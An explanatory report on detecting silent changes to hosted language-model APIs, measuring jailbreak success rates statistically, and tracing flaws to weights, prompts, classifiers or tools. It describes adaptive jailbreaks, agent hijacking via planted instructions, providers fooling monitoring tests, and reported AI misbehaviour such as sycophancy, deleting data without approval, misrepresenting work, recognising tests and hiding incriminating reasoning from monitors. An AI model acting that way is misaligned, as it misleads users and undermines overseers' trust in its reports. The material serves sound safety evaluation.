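Collecting hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Before a model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself.

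The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in groups and may use different hardware. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two samples, and n is the number of tokens seen, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

For example, suppose the log probabilities of two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 in the first sample, and −0.7 and −1.1 in the second. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so S is 0.15. Random splits then show how often noise alone would produce a value that large.

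Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some with as little as one step of extra training. They compared their test with Model Equality Testing and a test that tracks accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test's statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

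| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing performs worse here than in the 2024 results, partly because many of the changes were tiny. The team whose test came first also built the benchmark. All three tests performed poorly on LoRA fine-tuning, a low-compute method that changes the weights very little.

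The main drawback is that many services don't return log probabilities. The researchers tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned log probabilities. Those that did included all of xAI's available models and several of OpenAI's.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, but couldn't confirm what had happened. They asked four companies. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

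The researchers tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, from June to December 2025 and found no changes. Ristea and Mavroudis found 129 fingerprints for that model name in spring 2026. The periods don't overlap, so the results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a backend can change many times without a large effect on the model's output. The high threshold for S would also have hidden small effects.

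The 37 suspected changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change during a three-month gap between a jailbreak report and an attempt to reproduce it. The chance of a change during a week of testing would be under 2%. Rates varied a lot between hosts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Watching for broken ties

In February 2026 Chauvin and colleagues described a test called B3IT, which is nearly as cheap and needs only the text of the reply. At temperature 0 a model should always choose its highest-scoring token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights usually won't alter it. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the first token varies with rounding and server load. A small change to the weights will often break the tie, so the model then produces the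 same first token every time.

The researchers call these prompts border inputs and show mathematically that, as the temperature approaches 0, the signal from a small change disappears if there is one top token but grows without limit if tokens tie for the top. They find border inputs by sending many random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each one 50 times as a reference, and three times whenever they check for a change.

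The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in one sample but not the other. Suppose an unchanged service returns A or B with equal probability. Three new replies will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, and the rule would then give a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm on five such inputs at once is about 0.1%. The full method therefore uses five border inputs, measures how much the share of each token has changed, and averages the results.

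B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT works only where the tester can find border inputs, and the researchers found them on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer.

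The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the statistic stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more, which filters out brief fluctuations but misses short-lived changes. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of the old Mistral model in January, but the other seven have no direct confirmation.

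### What these tests can't show

A positive result means that the outputs changed, but it doesn't show why. New weights, a different system prompt, lower precision or another type of graphics chip can each change them. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately treat these causes alike because any of them could affect a researcher's results. Someone attributing a jailbreak needs further experiments to identify which cause was responsible.

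A negative result can also mislead, because tests that send short, harmless prompts such as the letter "x" are unlikely to trigger a safeguard classifier or send a request to a fallback model. A provider could retrain its classifier and block a jailbreak completely without changing the results of these tests. A tester who cares about refusals should therefore add a fixed set of prompts on the relevant subject, including harmless ones that the safeguards sometimes block.

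A provider that recognises the test prompts can defeat the test, for example by sending those prompts to the old version of the system or by returning stored replies from it. It can also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This made the test more expensive to run through OpenRouter, but Chauvin and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI did it to prevent monitoring.

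Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making test requests look like ordinary traffic by varying accounts, locations and patterns of use. They also suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the test, while keeping the rest private and changing them over time. If results change on the private prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the public set. These measures make cheating harder, but a provider could still work out the private prompts from its request logs.

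In an ordinary jailbreak test, a routine update partway through is a bigger concern than deliberate evasion. The tester can run a cheap change test before the first attempt and after the last, using the same account, region and access route. If the two change-test results differ, the tester should report jailbreak results from before and after the change separately, or repeat the whole experiment.

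### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the provider supplies cryptographic proof of what it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to change unnoticed. Ristea and Mavroudis outline how this could work for a hosted model:

1. The provider loads the weights and serving configuration into the protected environment and commits to them.
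2. The hardware issues an attestation report, which ties a signing key to that exact software and hardware.
3. The protected environment signs each answer with the key.
4. The tester checks the signature and saves the report with the test results.
5. Anyone who repeats the test later compares the new report with the saved one.

The tester doesn't need to see the weights. If the provider changes anything the report covers, the next report will be different, and the provider can't hide the change by giving the expected replies to known test prompts. For a jailbreak finding, the report would work much like the file hash of a downloaded model.

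The report covers only what the provider puts inside the protected environment. If the safeguard classifier or request router runs elsewhere, the provider could change it without changing the report. A matching report would then show that the weights were the same, but not that the whole configuration was. Even a trivial software update would change the report, so a mismatch, like a new `system_fingerprint`, doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

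Attestation requires the provider to have suitable hardware wherever it serves the model, do considerable engineering work, and run a system for managing the signing keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say no such key system currently exists for AI services. The provider also has to set up the protected environment honestly, and attestation offers no protection if the provider controls every part of the attestation system. They think attestation is best suited to regulation, where providers have a reason to cooperate with auditors, and recommend output tests for researchers who can't count on that cooperation.

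A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. The provider still has to cooperate, and the proofs are slow to generate. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which they considered too much overhead for high-performance servers.

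## Measuring a jailbreak's success rate and comparing two versions

Even when testers know which configuration they are attacking, one attempt rarely shows whether it has the flaw. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared the harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, of ten answers to each of its prompts. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores covered the whole range.

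Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't necessarily make a model give the same answer every time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. Answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What to decide before testing

The first section defined T as the configurations whose success rate p(c) is above a threshold θ. A tester can't observe p(c) directly, but can estimate it as s/n from s successes in n attempts. An affected-version claim therefore needs to include the measured rate, the number of attempts, the rule for scoring a success and the threshold.

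Testers should choose the threshold θ before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who gets 3 successes in 100 attempts can set θ at 1% and call the version affected, or set it at 5% and call it unaffected. Testers should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping at the first success tends to overstate the success rate.

The uncertainty in s/n can be expressed as a range. Monteuuis and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, which still works when the rate is close to 0 or 1. With p̂ = s/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

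[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the whole interval is above θ, the version is affected. If it is all below θ, the version is unaffected at that threshold. Otherwise the honest status is "unknown", which a CVE record also allows. With θ at 5%:

| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 to 7.1% | unknown |
| 0 | 100 | 0 to 3.7% | unaffected |
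| 3 | 100 | 1.0 to 8.5% | unknown |
| 12 | 100 | 7.0 to 19.8% | affected |

### No successes, and one success

Testers often write "not affected" after a run of failures. To see what the failures prove, find the highest rate that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 attempts, p is 5.8%, so the true rate could be that high. (The table gives 7.1% because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions.) The limit is roughly 3/n for n attempts without a success, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 attempts.

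If a jailbreak's true success rate against a version is 2%, all 50 attempts in a test will fail 36% of the time. A tester who then lists the version as unaffected leaves out a vulnerability that matters to anyone concerned about a 2% success rate.

A single success causes the opposite argument. If each attempt has a 1% chance and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

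1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts and gets one success, and the vendor replays the prompt 50 times and gets none. These results are compatible, since 50 attempts at a 1% success rate would all fail 61% of the time. Even so, the vendor may say that the finding doesn't reproduce, and the researcher may say that the model is broken. One correctly scored success proves that the rate isn't zero, but the size of the rate remains uncertain, since the interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

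A single success is also a poor basis for ranking versions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models, but attempts succeeded far more often against some models than others.

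The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across different requests. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), testers planted five kinds of malicious instruction in data that an agent would read. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. If all five had a 57% chance on every attempt, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, so some must have had a much lower chance.

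The average success rate per attempt can hide differences between requests. Suppose ten requests each have a 10% chance of success per attempt. After 25 attempts at each, about 93% of them will have succeeded at least once. Now suppose five requests have a 20% chance and the other five have none. The average for one attempt is still 10%, but after 25 attempts at each, about 50% will have succeeded at least once.

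In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a small number of attempts to estimate how a jailbreak's chance of success varies between requests, and predict from this its success rate over many more attempts. The prediction depends on the assumed shape of that variation. Others can check the prediction if the tester publishes the number of successes and attempts for each request.

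### How to count a success

A jailbreak request with a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. Someone could truthfully report any of these three figures as the attack success rate. The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure when an attacker can retry freely, while the chance of succeeding every time measures how dependable the jailbreak is.

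Mixing these rules can make a comparison meaningless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and scoring the most promising one, while the 31% came from generating one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, a set of 392 would contain at least one success 98% of the time.

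Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. With 50 tries per request at a high temperature, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A report that counts the best of many attempts should therefore include the same number of attempts without the jailbreak.

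The requests also have to be ones the policy prohibits answering. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" prompts from a published test set and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may only show that the model answers ordinary questions.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

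In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. These runs measure capability rather than safeguard failure, but each run either succeeds or doesn't, so the statistics are the same as for a jailbreak.

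Twice as many successes sounds like a large improvement. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, shows how easily chance could produce it:

1. Add up the successes. There were 9 in 20 runs.
2. Assume that the checkpoints are equally good, so any 9 of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successes. There are 167,960 ways to choose them.
3. Count the ways that give the older checkpoint three successes or fewer. There are 31,060.
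4. Add the equally lopsided results in the other direction, another 31,060.
5. Divide. The p-value is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37.

If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time, so these runs alone don't establish a difference. They don't establish that the checkpoints are equal either, because ten runs each are too few to detect many real differences.

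Other evidence suggests the newer checkpoint is better. It completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The research organisation Epoch AI calls the newer checkpoint much stronger, and thinks the checkpoints' shared name explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. People who thought the two were close had seen results from the early checkpoint. On the first network attack, GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

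AISI also records how many of the attack's 32 steps each run completes. The older checkpoint averaged 22. A pass-or-fail result omits this partial progress. For jailbreaks, a tester could grade how much of the prohibited content each answer contains, provided they fix the grading rule in advance.

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly

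n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts on each version.

| True rates | Attempts on each version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

Fisher's test needs somewhat more. Most jailbreak reports don't involve thousands of attempts, so they can't tell a 1% version from a 2% one.

Testing the same requests on both versions helps, because the tester can ignore requests that gave the same result on each. Suppose that out of 200 requests, 12 succeed only on the old version and 3 succeed only on the new one. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of those 15 requests would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

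### When the judge causes the difference

Most large tests use another language model, called a judge, to decide which answers are harmful. The judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If a version's true success rate is α, the average measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear to differ. In their example both true rates are 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both models. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates below reproduce that result for 100 answers from each model:

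| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

More attempts make this worse in one respect. With 10,000 answers from each model, the false difference would remain and its p-value would be tiny. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each version, estimate the judge's error rates separately, and solve for the true rate:

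α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5.

False positives matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a version gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then almost 6%, and about 85% of the flagged answers are harmless. When there are few enough flagged answers, people should read them all.

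Studies disagree about how inaccurate judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% for a larger Gemma model's. On some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong, so agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy.

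Those figures probably understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only the answers that a first judge had already flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges get right. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers and gives their share as 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found much closer agreement. Human reviewers marked 136 of 300 answers unsafe, and GPT-4o marked 150. On a separate set of about 3,150 answers, GPT-4o marked 417 unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 478. The gap is under 2% of the answers, but Haiku's count is about 15% higher. If a tester used GPT-4o to judge the old version and Haiku to judge the new one, the new version could look worse just because the judge changed.

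Using the same judge for both versions doesn't always make their success rates comparable. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed. A new version often has a new style, so the jailbreak's measured success rate can change even if the model is just as likely to comply.

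A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the answer harmful ten times out of ten, success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The extra verdicts made no difference when the judge's temperature was 0. They tested only open-weight models, and they give the size of the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so the exact figures call for caution.

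### A comparison with thousands of attempts

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It tested each model on 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks, for 15,652 attempts per model. One attack rewords a request once to make it more persuasive, and the other keeps revising its prompts in response to the model's answers. Five judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success.

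| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| at least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| all 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Franco chose as the main rule that four of five judges must agree. Fable 5 has the lowest success rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough and a lower rate when the rule is stricter. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the answers it reviewed, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

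With this many attempts, chance would move each of the main rates by less than half a percentage point if attempts were independent. The bigger problem is that Franco added Fable 5.1 in a later round and used a newer model to write the attacks, so some of Fable 5.1's higher rate may reflect a better attacker. Franco defends the direction of the difference but not its size, and says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

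Fable 5 also answered only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, the attack that revises its prompts succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from answering less often.

The rate across all attempts is the better measure for claims about which versions are affected, because a blocked request protects the user regardless of what blocked it. The answered-only rate also compares the models on different sets of prompts, and the ones Fable 5 declined may have been the most dangerous.

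### Replaying old prompts on a new version

When a new version comes out, the easiest test is to replay the prompts that worked on the old one. If those prompts fail, new ones may still exploit the same weakness.

CAISI's hijacking tests show how much more often attacks developed for a specific version can succeed than known attacks. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest one succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then used some of the test tasks to develop attacks for the new version. On the remaining tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

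Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a lot of computing power, so the results show what a determined attacker can do rather than what a casual user will encounter.

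*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well against fixed attacks. That figure is the highest among several attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so it doesn't estimate the success rate on ordinary tasks.

A fall in the success rate can also come from how the tester chose the prompt. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 20%. The best one has a 92% chance of scoring at least 4 out of 10, twice its true rate. It will probably do worse on the next version, even if that version is just as vulnerable. The tester should therefore rerun the chosen prompt on the old version too, while the provider still offers it.

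A fair comparison develops new attacks for each version with the same effort, then runs both sets on both versions. In this invented example, the vendor has just released version 2:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts developed on version 1 | 40% | 3% |
| Prompts developed on version 2 | 15% | 35% |

An attacker who adapts to each version succeeds 40% of the time on version 1 and 35% on version 2, a difference that could easily be chance in a small test. Someone who read only the top row would think the vendor had almost eliminated the flaw. If the tester has only replayed the old prompts, the report should give those prompts' success rate on version 2 and list that version's status as unknown until someone has tried new attacks on it.

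## Finding which component a flaw comes from

A fair comparison can show that a jailbreak succeeds far more often on version 2 than on version 1, but not why, because the provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt and the safeguard classifier in the same release. Which versions to report as affected depends on which change caused the difference. A flaw in the weights could affect every product that uses them, while a flaw in one product's system prompt affects only that product.

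### The swap experiment

To find the cause, a tester changes one component at a time and measures again:

1. List every component that differs between the configuration with the flaw and the one without it.
2. Fix the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the judge.
3. Measure the success rate on both configurations, close together in time.
4. Start from the configuration without the flaw, swap in one component from the other, and measure.
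5. Start from the configuration with the flaw, restore one component, and measure.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each component on the list.

Step 4 shows whether a component can produce the flaw by itself, and step 5 shows whether restoring it is enough to remove the flaw. The results can differ, so both steps are worth doing. If five components differ, the procedure takes 12 measurements, while testing every combination would take 32.

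Swapping one component can change more than the tester intended. For example, a new system prompt might trigger the safeguard classifier, which then sends the request to a fallback model. The tester would mistakenly attribute the fallback model's behavior to the new prompt. If the provider returns a model identifier, it helps the tester catch this.

Few people can swap everything. In the table, an outsider is a researcher with an ordinary API account:

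| Component | Developer | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | any saved version | models on offer, plus its own fine-tunes | models on offer |
| System prompt | all of it | its own instructions | only in a copy of the application |
| Safeguard classifier | yes | only filters it added | no |
| Tools | yes | those it connected | only in a copy of the application |
| Sampling settings | yes | those the API exposes | those the API exposes |
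| Precision and serving software | yes | only if it runs the weights | only for downloadable weights |

An outsider can build a copy of a deployer's application, but usually has to guess at its system prompt. Someone using only a chat site can change very little.

Some outside testers get special access. OpenAI let AISI run GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers and read its full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Gaps in access can still limit which versions testers can compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so for one measure Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

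### When two components cause a flaw together

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for customer service and also rewrites its system prompt. In this invented example, a jailbreak succeeds at these rates:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 6% |
| Fine-tune | 10% | 45% |

The new prompt alone adds 4 percentage points and the fine-tune alone adds 8. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 4 + 8 = 14%. The measured rate is 45%, and the extra 31 points are the interaction:

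I = p(both) − p(fine-tune only) − p(new prompt only) + p(neither)

I = 45 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 31

The 45% rate is also well above the 30% we would expect if the effects multiplied, given that the prompt triples the rate and the fine-tune multiplies it by five. With 200 attempts in each cell, the 95% interval for I runs from about 22 to 40 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Which component appears mainly responsible depends on which one the company adds first. If it adds the fine-tune first, the fine-tune accounts for 8 points of the increase and the prompt for 35. If it adds the prompt first, the prompt accounts for 4 points and the fine-tune for 39. The team that wrote the prompt and the team that trained the model could therefore each choose the order that attributes most of the increase to the other team's component.

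Neither component alone accounts for the flaw, so the record should name both and give all four rates. Those rates also help with the repair. Restoring the old prompt lowers the rate to 10%, and restoring the base model lowers it to 6%. If the company counts anything above 5% as affected, neither repair is enough by itself.

OpenAI's system card includes a two-by-two comparison. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, and measured how often they caused harm, for instance by making an unauthorised purchase or leaking data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which gives the model instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

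| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy alone lowers Sol's rate by 10.8 points, and switching from Sol to Astra without the policy lowers it by 15.4. If the effects added up, making both changes would give a rate of −7.4%, which is impossible. The effects overlap because much of what the policy prevents in Sol is behavior that Astra seldom shows even without it.

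Dropping the policy could more than double the rate of harmful outcomes for a deployer still using Sol, but someone who tested the policy only on Astra would conclude that it hardly matters. OpenAI gives users the policy by default, so most of them never encounter the configuration without it. The published rates don't include the number of runs, so it is hard to judge Astra's small fall from 3.4% to 3.0%.

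OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. Security researchers at CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities in the product and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit either, because of its other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. A tester who examined only the software could have dismissed the vulnerabilities as harmless.

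### What changing each component can do

**Weights.** Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning could undo it.

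A company that replaces one model with another can test the replacement on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, then had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce a new one. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Both rates are tiny, but the difference is unlikely to be chance.

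The swap is well designed but has two weak points. OpenAI ran each model with "its respective system prompt", so the prompt may have changed along with the weights. The monitor also judged the models by their chains of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The monitor could therefore flag Astra less often for the same conduct. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but removing those tasks left the difference between the models' results about as large.

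Anyone with downloaded weights can test whether a flaw comes from numerical precision by running the model at two precision levels and comparing the refusals. General output tests are a poor substitute because they can miss mild quantization, and borderline requests might be more sensitive to it than ordinary text.

**System prompt.** A model tested without a product's usual instructions can behave very differently from the product. OpenAI ran its deception tests on Astra without the standard instructions that all its products include to discourage deception. In one test, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. Because the models lacked those instructions, this result may be closer to what customers get when they build on the API with their own prompts than to what ChatGPT users see.

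**Sampling and reasoning settings.** Testers can easily change the number of attempts along with the temperature. The Llama 2 test by Chouldechova and colleagues combined 50 attempts per request with a high temperature, so it doesn't show how much the temperature contributed. Measuring that would require another 50 attempts per request at the usual temperature. Reasoning effort could also affect safety results indirectly, if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

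Usually, only the provider can turn safeguard classifiers on and off for the same weights. Anthropic's retraining of the Fable 5 biology classifier shows how much changing a classifier can affect results. Comparisons between models often don't separate the effects of the classifiers from those of the weights. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions hijacked Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI describes the Astra version as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't specify Sol's safeguards in that comparison. Astra's lower rate could therefore come from the weights, the safeguards or both.

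**Tools.** A tool can expose a weakness that the model already has. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave, such as revealing private information. Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none, so the failure depended on both the tool and the model. Removing a tool can also lead to failures. When OpenAI set tasks that needed a web search but disabled the search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

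### GPT-4o's sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This flaw appeared without a jailbreak, since most users had done nothing to provoke it.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May.

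That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the flaw to training. OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy.

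One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model to give more of the kinds of responses that users rated well. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would have missed this for the same reason it would miss the 45% in the invented example.

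OpenAI described the mechanism in detail, but its post gives no sycophancy rates for models trained with and without each change. OpenAI couldn't have got these rates from its pre-release tests, because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". To identify the training change responsible, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with individual changes left out, which nobody outside the company could do.

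Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The previous model didn't have the problem to the same degree, so the rollback supports attributing the problem to the update as a whole, but it doesn't show which part of the update was at fault.

For about a day, many users had the new weights with the edited prompt. Comparing the sycophancy rate from that period with Saturday's would show how much the prompt edit helped, but OpenAI published neither rate. A tester who compared Saturday's ChatGPT with Wednesday's might credit the rollback with an improvement that came partly from the prompt.

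Outsiders had little to work with beyond observing the behaviour, comparing saved conversations from before and after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and turning off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. ChatGPT used a custom GPT-4o that had received five major updates under the same name, and OpenAI admits that it didn't announce this one proactively and that its release notes lacked detail. The claim "GPT-4o is sycophantic" was therefore too broad, because the flaw, as reported, belonged to one update that lasted about four days.

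### Grok's changed instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and one version replies to posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

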